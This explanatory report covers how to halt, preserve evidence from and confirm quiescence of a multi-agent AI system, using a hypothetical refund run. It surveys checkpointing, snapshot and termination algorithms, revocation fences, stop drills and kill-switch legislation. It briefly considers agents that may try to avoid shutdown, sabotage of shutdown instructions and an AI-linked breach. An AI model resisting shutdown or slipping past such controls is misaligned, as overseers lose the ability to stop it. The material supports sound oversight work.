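| Model and harness versions, with their settings | To reproduce what the agents did | An automatic update replaces them |

The engine that Wang and colleagues built records an agent's conversation history and task list, whether the agent is idle or working, and when it read each file. The read times can show whether an agent read the refund list before or after the error entered it.

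An agent can lose track of a credential that still works. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that asks a cloud service for a new credential and fails before recording its identifier. After a restart, the agent asks for another and manages only that one. The first stays active, but the agent has no record of it. An operator should therefore get the list of credentials from the service that issued them as well as from the agents.

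For open calls, the operator needs the exact request and key. *ACRFence* (2026) reports experiments in which agents restored from a checkpoint made tool calls that differed from the originals, and checks for duplicates did not catch them. If the shop computes its keys from a tool's inputs, a restored refund agent that words the payment reference differently gets a new key, and the provider treats the refund as new.

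### Evidence copies and checkpoints

An evidence copy should preserve everything as it was, including the errors and half-finished work that a checkpoint meant for resuming a run often has to leave out or repair.

Roman and Roman's framework can save a whole conversation to a file and continue it later, even with another company's model. Model providers reject a history in which tool calls and results don't match, so the framework deletes any result without a matching call before it contacts the model. But if an interruption had damaged the record of a refund call and left only its result, the framework would delete the only sign in the conversation that the refund went through.

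*Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents under controlled permissions, also discards material for good reasons. Its checkpoints include messages, actions the model has requested but the system hasn't finished, and records of the agent's permissions. When it starts a new copy of an agent from a checkpoint, it drops the pending actions and any expired or revoked permissions. A new refund agent should not inherit a pending £100 refund, but an investigator would want to see that refund.

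Old checkpoints can also be deleted automatically. According to Wu and colleagues, Hermes, a general-purpose agent, keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project by default and skips any file larger than 10 MB. If the shop let such an agent keep working after an incident, newer checkpoints could replace those from before it.

*Agentao* keeps its replay log separate from its saved sessions. The replay log is append-only, and each entry records one event. A saved session holds what an agent needs to continue, such as the conversation, the task and the active permissions, along with pointers into the replay log. The paper advises treating replay logs as sensitive data. The shop's log would contain customers' details and perhaps a working provider credential, so the shop should limit who can read the evidence copy and should rotate any credential that appears in it.

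### What existing checkpoints leave out

Wu and colleagues examined 12 systems that save and restore agents, and sorted them by what they save.

| Kind of checkpoint | What it saves | What it usually leaves out | When it saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Conversation, task progress, steps still to run | Files and running programs | LangGraph at the end of each step; CrewAI by default when a task completes |
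| Workspace | Project files | Program memory, running services, files elsewhere | Hermes before a file change; the coding agent Cline after one |
| Whole sandbox | Files, memory and running programs | Anything the framework stores outside the sandbox | E2B when the application requests it |

A sandbox is a closed-off environment, often a small virtual machine, where an agent runs its tools. None of these checkpoints covers effects outside the sandbox, such as payments or emails. Wu and colleagues found no general mechanism in the 12 systems for linking such an effect to the checkpoint that should record it.

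When a checkpoint is saved matters as much as what it covers. If a LangGraph step sends a refund and the operator kills the process before the step ends, the latest checkpoint dates from before the refund. The gap could be much larger with CrewAI's default. If the shop had given each refund agent its whole share of the list as a single task, the last checkpoint might predate all 240 confirmed refunds.

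Even a checkpoint that saves everything can combine parts from different moments. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, an agent fixes a faulty file, tests it and notes that the tests passed. A restore then brings back the note along with the file from before the fix. Cline lets users restore the files, the task history or both, so they can create this kind of mismatch without noticing.

*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) saves a sandbox's files and memory as a pair. Restoring only the files can leave a running program holding in memory file contents that no longer exist, while restoring only the memory can leave it working on files that have changed. DeltaBox records only what changed since the previous checkpoint, which makes saving very fast. The team measured three systems on a software-repair workload.

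| Sandbox system | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---:|---:|
| E2B, on the researchers' own machines | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| DeltaBox | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms |

DeltaBox's restore time applies to its fast path, and a slower fallback takes about 9 ms. Dong and colleagues built the system for agents that try many solutions and backtrack, not for emergencies. DeltaBox saves state between actions and keeps connections to the model outside the saved copy.

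*TenonAgent* (2026) specifies when an agent is between actions. It removes a sandbox from memory only when the current action and every program it started have ended and their outcomes are recorded. Later actions must also not depend on anything still running, and any files they need must be in designated folders. If a workflow breaks these conditions, TenonAgent leaves the sandbox in memory. A refund agent with four calls open would have to wait up to about 4 seconds to meet them.

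A copy meant for resuming must also include the replies an agent has already received. According to *Resume Means Resume* (2026), *Crab* saves sandboxes at the operating-system level and supplies stored responses after a restore, so that the agent doesn't repeat completed actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep state over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

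### How copying can lose or duplicate a refund

Suppose the shop copies the agents' state one agent at a time while they are still running. The run has 600 refunds, and order 417 is about to move from the orchestrator to a refund agent.

If the operator copies the orchestrator first, the copied table lists order 417 as waiting. The orchestrator then sends the assignment, and the refund agent receives it before the operator copies that agent. Order 417 now appears in both copies, which together account for 601 refunds. A run resumed from them could pay the customer twice.

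In the opposite order, the operator copies the refund agent before the assignment arrives. The orchestrator then sends the assignment and marks order 417 as dispatched, and the operator copies the orchestrator after that. Neither copy contains the assignment, and the total is 599. In a correct run, this would leave a customer without a refund, but here the operator could miss a wrong refund that is about to go out.

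Comparing clocks doesn't reliably fix this, because clocks on separate machines differ and a message may be in transit at the chosen moment. The record also has to include the state of the connection between the agents.

### The Chandy–Lamport algorithm

*Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) describes an algorithm that records the state of a running system without losing or duplicating messages. Each process records its own state. To work out which messages were in transit, the processes use a special message called a marker, which separates messages sent before the sender recorded its state from those sent after.

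There are two rules. A process that has recorded its state must send a marker on every outgoing connection before it sends anything else. A process that receives a marker does one of two things:

- If it hasn't yet recorded its state, it does so now, and records that connection as empty.
- If it has, it records as "in transit" every message that arrived on that connection after it recorded its state and before the marker.

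Suppose the orchestrator and one refund agent have a connection in each direction. The orchestrator has just sent the agent the assignment for order 417, but the assignment hasn't arrived yet.

1. The refund agent starts the snapshot. It records its own state, without order 417, and sends a marker to the orchestrator.
2. The assignment for order 417 arrives. The agent handles it as usual and also notes it for the snapshot.
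3. The agent's marker reaches the orchestrator, which records its own state, with order 417 marked as dispatched. It records the connection from the agent as empty and sends a marker back.
4. The orchestrator's marker reaches the agent. The agent stops noting messages and records that order 417 was in transit from the orchestrator.

The combined snapshot records order 417 as sent by the orchestrator, in transit, and not yet received by the agent, so it counts the refund once.

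The algorithm gives the same total if the orchestrator starts the snapshot just before it sends the assignment. The orchestrator records order 417 as waiting, sends its marker and then sends the assignment. The marker arrives first, so the agent records its state before it receives order 417. If the assignment arrived before the marker, the agent would already have order 417 when it recorded its state, and the snapshot would count the refund twice. Messages on each connection therefore have to arrive in the order they were sent.

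The snapshot may describe a combination of states that never existed at any one instant. Chandy and Lamport prove that the system could have passed through that combination between the start and the end of the snapshot if some events that didn't affect each other had happened in a different order. This is good enough for resuming a run, but an investigator can't assume the snapshot shows the system at a particular moment, and needs timestamped logs to establish when each event happened.

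### Where the algorithm's assumptions fail

Chandy and Lamport assume that connections deliver every message, in order, after a finite delay. *Asynchronous Checkpoint for Eventually Consistent Databases* (2025) notes that later variants do not need ordered delivery but still require each process to record its own state in one indivisible step. This is hard for an agent whose conversation, files and memory are stored in different places.

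Outside services cause a bigger problem, because the snapshot requires every process to take part. If a refund agent sends a marker to the payment provider, the provider won't record its state or send a marker back. Without that returned marker, the agent can't determine which replies were in transit. The snapshot can show that the agent had requested a refund and received no reply, but not whether the provider had paid it.

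The provider also keeps working after the snapshot. Wu and colleagues describe a restored system as a mixture of saved state, any state the checkpoint didn't cover, and the outside world as it is at the time of the restore. Even if the shop restored a perfect copy of its agents from before the 12 refunds, some of those customers would already have £100.

A killed agent can't take part in a snapshot either, so the algorithm is most useful for routine copies made before anything goes wrong. During an emergency, pausing every agent and holding the queue is simpler and often works. Nothing inside the system then changes, so the operator can copy the agents and the queue in any order, but still has to copy both. Many queues keep an assignment until the agent confirms that it has finished, so an assignment in progress can appear in both copies. Order numbers let the operator recognise these duplicates.

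### Keeping the log complete through an interruption

A snapshot can't show what happened at the provider, so the shop depends on a log of what its agents sent. *Agentao*'s design requires three entries, in order, for every tool call it executes: the decision to permit the call, its start, and its completion or failure. A denied or cancelled call must also have a decision and a final "cancelled" entry. When the host application cancels a turn, the harness writes the missing final entries, so every call that starts in the log also has an end.

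Marking calls "cancelled" makes the log easier to read, but a refund marked that way may still go through. Marking such calls "outcome unknown" instead would give the operator a list of refunds to check.

A forced halt also breaks the rule, because it ends the program that writes the entries. The 12 open refunds would then have a start entry but no final entry, which is useful here because it identifies exactly the calls the shop has to ask about. This works only if the harness saves the start entry, with the idempotency key, before it sends the refund. If it sends the refund first, a kill before the write can leave a payment with no entry. The log should also be stored where the agent can't alter it and where deleting the sandbox won't delete it.

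The *Agentao* paper contains no quantitative evaluation, so how often the harness meets its own rule under real interruptions is an open question.

### RETIRE and the model server

The server that runs the model also holds state. As the model works through a long prompt, the server stores intermediate results, known as the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to process the same text again. During a stop, cancelling a request to this server doesn't always end its output. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Serving a Revisable World*, tested vLLM, a widely used server program. Over 18 trials, applications received 170 tokens (pieces of text) from requests they had already aborted. If late text completed a tool call, a harness that was still running might carry it out.

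The team, from NVIDIA, built a system called RETIRE for cases where a user or a program replaces an agent's plan midway. Every piece of work carries the version number of the plan it belongs to. RETIRE handles the replacement in five stages:

1. It makes the new version current, and from then on rejects any output that carries the old number.
2. It starts no more work for the old version, and waits until nothing can still write to the stored results it wants to keep.
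3. It finds the part of those results that the old and new prompts have in common, and checks that it is valid.
4. It starts the new version from there.
5. It frees the rest of the old version's memory later.

Zhang and colleagues call this "revoke first, preserve second". In their tests, no output from an old version reached the application. When results for half the prompt could be reused, the median time until the new version's first token fell from 1,127 to 951 milliseconds. The team also used artificial prompts to replay the timing of the busiest two minutes from a month of recorded coding-agent interruptions. With ordinary aborts, 40,499 obsolete tokens reached the application and only 3 of the 9 final versions made progress, whereas with RETIRE no obsolete tokens reached it and all 9 made progress.

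These tests, run by the developers themselves, cover speed and late output. RETIRE keeps only what the next version can use, so it isn't a way to collect evidence. It also leaves outside actions to the software that runs the agents, so it would do nothing about the 12 refunds.

Two of its principles still apply to the shop. The operator should withdraw an old run's authority before spending time on copies, and should make sure that nothing can write to the data while copying it. In a further test, the researchers altered the contents of stored results but left the identifiers and the number of blocks unchanged, and the model's output changed in all three trials. A matching list of file names doesn't prove that a copy is good, so the operator should compare checksums, which are short codes computed from the contents.

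### Six possible orders

An operator can halt, isolate and record in any of six orders. In the table, halting means killing the agents, isolating means cutting all their network connections, and recording means copying whatever state remains. The entries are inferred from how each step works rather than from experiments.

| Order | What it loses or risks | When it may be right |
|---|---|---|
| Halt, isolate, record | Memory and open replies; restarted agents can act until the cut takes hold | Killing is the fastest control available |
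| Halt, record, isolate | Memory and open replies; restarted or overlooked agents can act throughout the recording | Nothing can restart, and the recording needs the network |
| Isolate, halt, record | Open replies, clean-up at outside services and logs sent elsewhere; then memory | Data is leaving, and the agents' memory matters little |
| Isolate, record, halt | Open replies, clean-up and remote logs; agents can change local files during the recording | An attacker may control an agent whose memory matters |
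| Record, halt, isolate | Harm continues during the recording, and the copy misses whatever happens after it | The agents are doing no harm, and the operator wants to study them |
| Record, isolate, halt | The same, plus replies and remote logs after the cut | The same, when cutting the network is easier than finding every process |

The order affects how much the shop overpays. Suppose the shop needs 20 seconds to copy everything and its supervisor program restarts killed agents after 5 seconds. If the operator records first, the agents complete 60 more refunds during the copying, which adds £5,400 to the overpayment. If the operator kills the agents, then records, then isolates, the restarted agents run for 15 seconds and complete 45 refunds, which adds £4,050. If the operator kills the agents and cuts the network within the next 5 seconds, the restarted agents send nothing, but the contents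 of the killed agents' memory are lost.

Recording first is therefore justified only if the saved state is worth more than the harm the agent does in the meantime. Faster copying reduces that harm. So does a snapshot that pauses the agent, as E2B's does, because the agent can't send anything new during the pause. But E2B lets the original agent continue afterwards, so the operator still has to stop it.

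### A default order

The table makes the choice look harsher than it usually is, because halting and isolating both come in milder forms. A gateway can refuse new refunds and still let replies and logs through. A pause stops an agent and leaves its memory intact. An operator with these controls can first take the steps that prevent harm without destroying information, and leave the destructive ones until last:

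1. Refuse new effects at the gateway.
2. Hold the queue, stop the supervisor program from restarting agents, and tell the harnesses to start nothing new.
3. Wait for replies to open calls, with a time limit.
4. Pause the agents and copy their state, starting with whatever would disappear soonest: memory and open calls, then the queue, then files and logs.
5. Cut the remaining connections and end the processes.

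The wait for replies comes before the pause because a paused agent can't process a reply, and its connection may time out. In the refund run, all 12 replies would normally arrive within a 5-second limit, and the shop would still have the agents' memory.

RETIRE's tests support withdrawing authority before preserving state, but only inside a model server. The rest of this order is inferred from what each step destroys, so teams should rehearse it with harmless actions before relying on it.

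The order should change if the shop has no gateway or suspects that some refunds bypass it. The operator should then use whichever control stops the payments soonest, even if that means killing the agents and losing their memory. Refunds are going out at £270 a second, and little in the agents' memory is worth a long delay at that rate.

If an attacker may control an agent, the operator should fully isolate it first, without waiting for replies. The operator can then pause the agent from outside and copy its memory. A one-way route for logs can stay open if it was set up beforehand. The operator should treat an agent that may be trying to avoid shutdown the same way, and shouldn't tell it to stop first, because that would warn it.

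When another company's agent has taken on work, however, the shop should keep its connection to that agent open until it has cancelled the work and received the agent's answer. An agent halfway through moving records between two databases should also keep its connections until it reaches a safe point, if the move itself is sound.

Recording can come first when the delay does almost no harm. For example, if an agent that can only read public documents starts behaving strangely, operators can record it for a few minutes before halting or isolating it, because its live behaviour may be the most useful evidence there is.

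### What the shop can still save

The shop's operator killed the agents and closed the gateway before recording anything, so the contents of the refund agents' memory are lost. The restarted agents have also emptied the queue. The operator now stops the supervisor program and pauses the restarted agents before they add more to the old log files.

The gateway's log makes up for much of this, as long as it includes the refunds the gateway released as well as those it refused. The log then holds 252 releases and 90 refusals, each with an idempotency key. Subtracting these 342 from the customer list leaves the 258 refunds that the orchestrator never dispatched, even if its task table was lost with it.

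If the refund agents' harness wrote each reply to disk as it arrived, the shop can find the 12 open refunds by checking which of the 252 releases have no matching reply. If the harness kept the replies only in memory, the shop has to ask the provider about all 252.

The email agent is in better condition because the operator paused it instead of killing it. The shop can use a copy of its memory and outgoing mail to list the customers who have already been emailed about a £100 refund. The operator also saves the list of scheduled jobs, one of which is still active and retries refused refunds every night.

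## Checking that nothing can still act

The shop's operator has closed the gateway, stopped the supervisor program and paused the restarted refund agents. A dashboard of running agents would now show no refund activity. It would also have shown none right after the operator killed the agents, even though 90 assignments were in the queue and the provider had 12 refunds. An opinion article in Gulf News warns that a "quiet dashboard" can mislead a business because connected services may still be processing earlier instructions.

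The operator needs to establish quiescence, the condition in which no work started under a given authority can still cause a new effect. In the refund run, that authority is the job the shop gave the orchestrator, along with the permissions the agents received for it. Quiescence doesn't undo damage, so the 240 wrong refunds remain paid even if the run can't send another.

### Idle agents and messages in transit

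Checking the agents one by one can give the wrong answer even if every check is accurate. Suppose a refund agent sends a message asking a helper agent to issue a refund, and then has nothing left to do. Both agents are idle while the message is in transit. An operator who checks them at that moment finds no activity, but a second later the helper issues the refund.

Chandy and Lamport's snapshot algorithm records messages in transit, so an operator can repeat the snapshot until it shows that all agents are idle and all connections are empty. A termination-detection algorithm is more direct because it reports when every agent is idle and no work message is in transit.

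### Dijkstra–Scholten on four agents

Edsger Dijkstra and Carel Scholten published such an algorithm in 1980. It applies to work that starts at one process and spreads to others, as an orchestrator's work does. Every work message needs an acknowledgement, and each agent counts the messages it has sent that still lack one. The agents that have work form a tree, with the orchestrator at the top, and follow three rules:

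1. An agent outside the tree that receives work joins the tree, with the sender as its parent. It holds back its acknowledgement of that message.
2. An agent already in the tree acknowledges any further work message at once.
3. An agent that has finished its work and has a count of zero acknowledges its parent's message and leaves the tree.

When the orchestrator is idle and its own count is zero, all the work has ended.

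In the example below, an orchestrator uses two refund agents, A and B, and both can pass refunds to a helper. The numbers show how many unacknowledged messages each agent has.

| Event | Orchestrator | A | B | Helper |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The orchestrator sends work to A and B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A passes a refund to the helper, which takes A as its parent | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B passes a refund to the helper | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
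| The helper acknowledges B's message at once | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B finishes and acknowledges the orchestrator | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A finishes its own refunds but has to wait | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The helper finishes both refunds and acknowledges A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A acknowledges the orchestrator | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

While A waits, only the helper is still working, but the orchestrator's count is still 1. An agent with unfinished work always holds back an acknowledgement, which keeps its parent's count above zero. The parent then can't leave the tree either, and so on up to the orchestrator. A message in transit also keeps its sender's count above zero.

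The basic algorithm assumes that no agent fails and no message gets lost. If the operator kills the helper before it acknowledges A, A waits forever, and the algorithm never reports that the work has ended, whether or not it has. Killing the orchestrator, as the shop's operator did, removes the only process that could report the end.

### What the algorithm misses

Even if every count reaches zero, the shop could still send money in several ways:

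- **A live credential.** An agent may have copied the provider key to a program outside the tree.
- **A timer.** The shop's nightly job retries refused refunds, whether or not any agent is running.
- **A prepared payment.** An agent can reserve money with a provider and finish while the provider is still able to pay it out.

In principle, the shop could include the timer and the provider in the tree. But the provider would then have to delay its acknowledgement until it could no longer pay, which ordinary payment services don't do.

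The algorithm can also be too strict. The orchestrator started the stock agent too, so the tree isn't empty until that agent finishes, even though it can't send refunds. Zhu and Wang make both criticisms in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (September 2026). Their protocol tracks whether a particular authority can still cause effects, regardless of whether agents are busy.

### Zhu and Wang's counterexample

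Zhu and Wang describe a remote worker that serves two jobs, A and B. Either job alone gives the worker enough authority to run. Before the shutdown, job A places a message in a durable queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The controller cancels job A and receives a response confirming success. It revokes the token that started the job and detects that the local process has exited.

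All three observations are correct, but job A can still act. The queue accepted its message before the shutdown, and none of the three controls affected the queue or the reservation. The worker can therefore still read the message and turn the reservation into a completed effect.

Deleting the worker to stop job A would also stop job B. Leaving the worker running could let job A's leftover work continue under the worker's general permission to run. A correct stop therefore has to block everything that depends on job A's authority while letting job B's work continue under its own.

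### How the protocol works

The protocol gives each authority a version number, much as RETIRE does for an agent's plans. Stopping the refund job would take five steps:

1. **End the authority.** A central ledger retires the current version. From then on, nobody can use it to issue credentials, delegate work or widen permissions. The same transaction fixes a list of every agent, service and connection that the old version could reach, and of every transfer already sent under it.
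2. **Find the work that depends on it.** The ledger records which authority each piece of work is using. Work that could also run under another valid authority may continue, but only after the system checks it again and moves it to that authority. Work that needs both authorities has to end.
3. **Install a fence at each provider.** The provider records the fence in the same log as the effects it accepts, so each effect falls clearly before or after it. The provider issues a receipt for every effect it accepted before the fence and refuses any that arrive later.
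4. **Account for every transfer.** Each handover between services has a unique number, one record of its sending and one record of its end. The recipient may have accepted it, a fence may have refused it, or it may have expired.
5. **Combine the evidence.** Each service signs a report, and a verifier checks that the reports concern the same stop and cover the whole list.

Refunds can continue after step 1, because an agent that already has the old authority can still reach a provider until the fence is in place. The protocol allows effects in that gap as long as each one gets a receipt. Each provider's own log determines the order of effects, so the companies' clocks don't have to match.

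Step 4 covers a case that separate reports would miss. Suppose one provider reports that its outgoing queue is empty, then sends a message, and another reports that its incoming queue is empty, then receives that message. Both reports were true when made, but work is still pending. The verifier matches individual transfer numbers because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out in a total.

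The verifier can give three answers.

| Answer | When the verifier gives it |
|---|---|
| Quiescent | The evidence is complete, and nothing on the list can cause a new effect under the old authority |
| Not quiescent | The evidence shows something that can still act, or an effect that a provider accepted after its fence |
| Indeterminate | Evidence is missing or conflicting, and nothing is known to be active |

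If the check has found a live item, the answer is "not quiescent", even if some evidence is missing. If the answer is anything other than "quiescent", no amount of waiting changes it to "quiescent".

Zhu and Wang prove that the protocol never wrongly returns "quiescent" if nine assumptions hold. The hardest to meet in practice is probably that the list from step 1 is complete. If a listed service supplies no evidence, the result is indeterminate, but the proof doesn't cover unlisted routes. If the shop left its nightly retry job off the list, it could get the result "quiescent" and still pay refunds that night.

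### The late-effect tests

Zhu and Wang wrote a reference version of the protocol and tested it on 17 cases. A separate worker process scheduled an effect, the controller then sent a cancellation, and the worker acknowledged it before submitting the effect. Because the effect was already scheduled, the cancellation could not have arrived before there was any work to cancel.

| What the controller did | Cases | What happened to the late effect |
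|---|---:|---|
| Cancelled the work | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancelled it and ended the authority, without a fence | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancelled it, ended the authority and installed a fence | 2 | Refused in both |

The fence also held in two harder cases: when the ledger program restarted after the fence was in place, and when a process that had opened the ledger before the stop tried to act on its outdated copy.

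In another case, the provider accepted two effects before its fence, one of them after the authority had ended. The verifier still returned "quiescent" once both effects had receipts. An operator who gets that result therefore has to read the receipts to learn what the run did before the fence.

All 17 cases came out as Zhu and Wang had specified in advance. Their separate checking program agreed on all 17 and rejected 44 deliberately falsified records. These tests check whether a program follows its design, so the counts aren't failure rates. The "provider" was a local program that recorded harmless entries, and no real payment service, network or language model took part. The result agrees with Khan's tests of real agent frameworks, where effects also occurred after an acknowledged cancellation and an outside gate refused them.

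### Providers that reveal nothing

The protocol needs outside service providers to cooperate. A provider can do this by answering a status query, installing a fence, issuing final receipts or guaranteeing that unfinished requests expire. Zhu and Wang call a provider "opaque" if it offers none of these, and with such a provider the answer is always indeterminate.

Better analysis can't get around this. Suppose that when the connection closed, the provider either dropped one of the shop's 12 open refunds or put it into a slow fraud check and will pay it tomorrow. The shop sees the same unanswered call in both cases, so any rule that classifies the system as quiescent in the first case would wrongly do the same in the second.

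Waiting helps only if the provider guarantees a time limit. If its contract guaranteed that unfinished refunds expire after 24 hours, the shop could count a refund as closed after that. Expiring credentials are a weaker substitute because, like revoked ones, they may not stop refunds the provider has already accepted. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends them in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* so that agents don't keep their access forever.

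If a provider never answers, a run can stay indeterminate forever. Zhu and Wang don't allow managers to declare the incident over just because a week has passed quietly. The company may escalate the problem or contain it, for example by keeping the fence in place, but it must still classify the run as indeterminate.

### The answer for the 342 dispatched refunds

The shop has no such protocol, but its operator can apply the same reasoning by hand. The system is not quiescent at first, because the nightly job is still active and could resubmit the refused refunds under a new run label, which would get them past the gateway. The operator disables the job and ends the paused refund agents after copying the logs.

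The 342 dispatched refunds then fall into three groups.

| Group | Refunds | Evidence of how they ended | Can they still cause a payment? |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Confirmed | 240 | The provider's confirmation | No, they have already been paid |
| Refused | 90 | The gateway's record of each refusal | No, as long as the fence stays in place |
| No reply | 12 | None; the gateway recorded only their release | Unknown |

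The 12 refunds without a reply make the answer for the whole run indeterminate, even though the shop can account for more than 96% of the dispatched refunds. If the provider listed any of the 12 as still pending, the answer would change to "not quiescent". If it supplied a final result for each, the refunds would no longer prevent an answer of "quiescent".

The gateway would still reject the 258 undispatched refunds. Refund emails are also effects, so before the shop can call the whole run quiescent, it has to revoke the email agent's permission to send them and account for any already in the outgoing mail.

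### A stop drill for the whole team

Operators should find out which services can still act before a real incident. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which the organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access to systems and are no longer doing anything. The article argues for drilling agents as a team, since tests of single agents can miss what agents do together, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

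A drill for the shop could use the real orchestrator, sub-agents, queue and supervisor program, but a test provider that moves no money. It should include conditions that make stopping difficult, such as slow calls, lost replies, automatic restarts and a scheduled job. The organisers should press the stop at a random moment, because a stop may work between two steps and fail in the middle of one.

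The test provider's log should supply the results, because the agents' own reports may be wrong. Three measures describe most of what the shop needs to know:

- **Time to the last effect** runs from the stop command to the last refund the test provider pays.
- **Late effects** are refunds paid after the control panel has reported that the run has stopped.
- **Unknown outcomes** are refunds whose result the operator still can't establish when the drill ends.

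The following results are calculated for a hypothetical drill. Each run starts with 12 open calls and 90 queued refunds. The test provider completes every call it has received, at even intervals over 4 seconds. The supervisor restarts killed agents after 5 seconds. When the operator kills the agents, the control panel reports a stop half a second later. In a graceful stop, the panel waits for the last reply before reporting that the system has stopped.

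| Stop tested | Time to the last effect | Late effects | Unknown outcomes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kill the agents and leave the gateway open | About 35 seconds | 101 | 12 |
| Close the gateway and kill the agents | 4 seconds | 11 | 12 |
| Close the gateway, wait for the open calls, then end the agents | 4 seconds | 0 | 0 |

The last two stops take the same time, so the shop needs the other two measures to tell them apart. Late effects can also mislead on their own. A vendor could reduce them to zero by making the control panel wait a minute before reporting a stop, even if refunds continued for most of that minute. The time to the last effect would still show how long the refunds continued.

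The organisers have to keep watching the test provider for longer than the longest delay in the system. A drill that ends after a minute can't detect a nightly job or a token that still works an hour later. They can run the nightly job earlier or leave the test provider running overnight.

Before seeing the test provider's log, the operator should also write down which refunds went out. Comparing this list with the log shows whether the shop would have declared the run over too early. If the operator answers "quiescent" while the test provider has a payment pending, the drill has failed, even if nobody sees a late effect.

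A drill can also measure how long people take to give the command. Gulf News reports that OpenAI's rule for its most severe monitoring alerts is to pause the relevant activity unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. That limit might suit an investigation of a research model but is far too long for the refund run.

### What 30 clean drills prove

Suppose the shop runs 30 drills and sees no late effect in any of them. Let *p* be the chance that a stop leaves at least one late effect. If the drills are independent, the chance of 30 clean ones in a row is

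*(1 − p)³⁰*

If *p* were 9.5%, this would be about 5%. So the shop can rule out rates above 9.5% with 95% confidence, but its perfect record is still compatible with a rate of almost one in ten. For *n* clean drills, the upper limit is *1 − 0.05^(1/n)*, or roughly *3 ÷ n* when *n* is large.

| Drills, all without a late effect | Highest late-effect rate still compatible at 95% confidence |
|---:|---:|
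| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single failure in 30 drills raises the limit to about 15%. The shop should then fix the cause and start counting again, because the earlier drills tested the system as it was before the fix.

Each drill counts once, however many refunds it contains. Thirty drills with 12 open calls each are not 360 independent tests, because one missing fence could let through all 12 calls in a drill. For the same reason, repeating a drill with the same stop moment and timing adds little. The limit also applies only to the conditions in the drills. If none included a lost connection to the gateway, even 299 clean drills would provide little evidence about a stop during an outage.

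The same arithmetic applies to published results. All 42 of Airlock's main runs were clean, but even if the runs were fully independent, that result is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 7%. To show a rate below 1%, a company needs about 300 varied drills, which is realistic only if it automates them.

### What the law asks

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to override or reverse the system's output and to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a "safe state". The Act would probably not class the shop's refund agents as high-risk.

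Article 14 doesn't define a safe state or mention queued work, delegated tasks or effects in other companies' systems. A regulator could reasonably argue that a system isn't in a safe state if its stop button leaves 90 wrong payments in a live queue. The wording supports that reading but doesn't require it, so the article covers dispatched work at most by implication. It also sets no test for whether a stop has worked.

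In the United States, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a bill before the House of Representatives. In the version dated 13 July 2026, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to issue rules within 90 days of enactment. Companies would have to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop inference, which means running the model to produce output
- end users' access
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
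- shut the technology down

The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. It applies only if the company also offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The shop would not qualify, but the company that supplies its model might.

After a serious incident, the Secretary could order any of these actions. Such incidents include sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage. The company would have to preserve the model and its operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The Secretary would then have to verify this through an audit, an inspection or another forensic review. A company that violated the emergency provisions could be fined up to $20 million a day.

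That verification goes further than anything in Article 14, but it only checks compliance with the order. Suppose the order required the shop's model supplier to stop inference. An audit would confirm that the supplier had complied, even if an ordinary program was still reading the queue and sending the 90 refunds.

The bill defines an AI system broadly enough to include software and tools that use AI to operate autonomously, so the Secretary's rules might extend a shutdown to a harness. None of the listed actions expressly requires a company to cancel queued work or find out what outside services have done with it, although the preserved records could help investigators trace dispatched work.

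Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced an AI kill switch bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill might not have covered that breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties. The breach began during a test of a model OpenAI had not released.

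As of 26 November 2026, the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. Otherwise, the bill lapses and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

A related Senate bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would require developers of advanced AI systems to install a kill switch. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy tried on 16 September to advance it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul objected that an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical software. In Kennedy's public description of the bill, the companies would control the switch. The description doesn't cover work that agents have already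 dispatched.

A switch held by the model's developer also doesn't automatically stop copies of the model that other organisations run themselves, as Gulf News explains. Jason Rebholz of the security company Evoke Security told IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible to implement today". He recommends that companies control their own agents and defend against everyone else's. The shop's contracts can do more for it than any of these texts would. It could require its payment provider to offer a fence, a status query for each refund and a guaranteed expiry time for unfinished requests.

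## Settling actions that were interrupted halfway

The shop's own records show the status of 588 of its 600 refunds, but not whether the other 12 went through. An interrupted action can be in one of four states, and each needs a different response.

| State of the action | What to do | In the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| Never sent | Discard the old request | 258 refunds the orchestrator never dispatched and 90 the gateway refused |
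| Sent, outcome unknown | Ask the receiver | 12 refunds the agents had sent without receiving a reply |
| Completed | Record it, and compensate if it was wrong | 240 confirmed refunds |
| Partly completed across several systems | Finish the missing steps or compensate for the finished ones | Any of the 12 that the provider paid but the shop never recorded |

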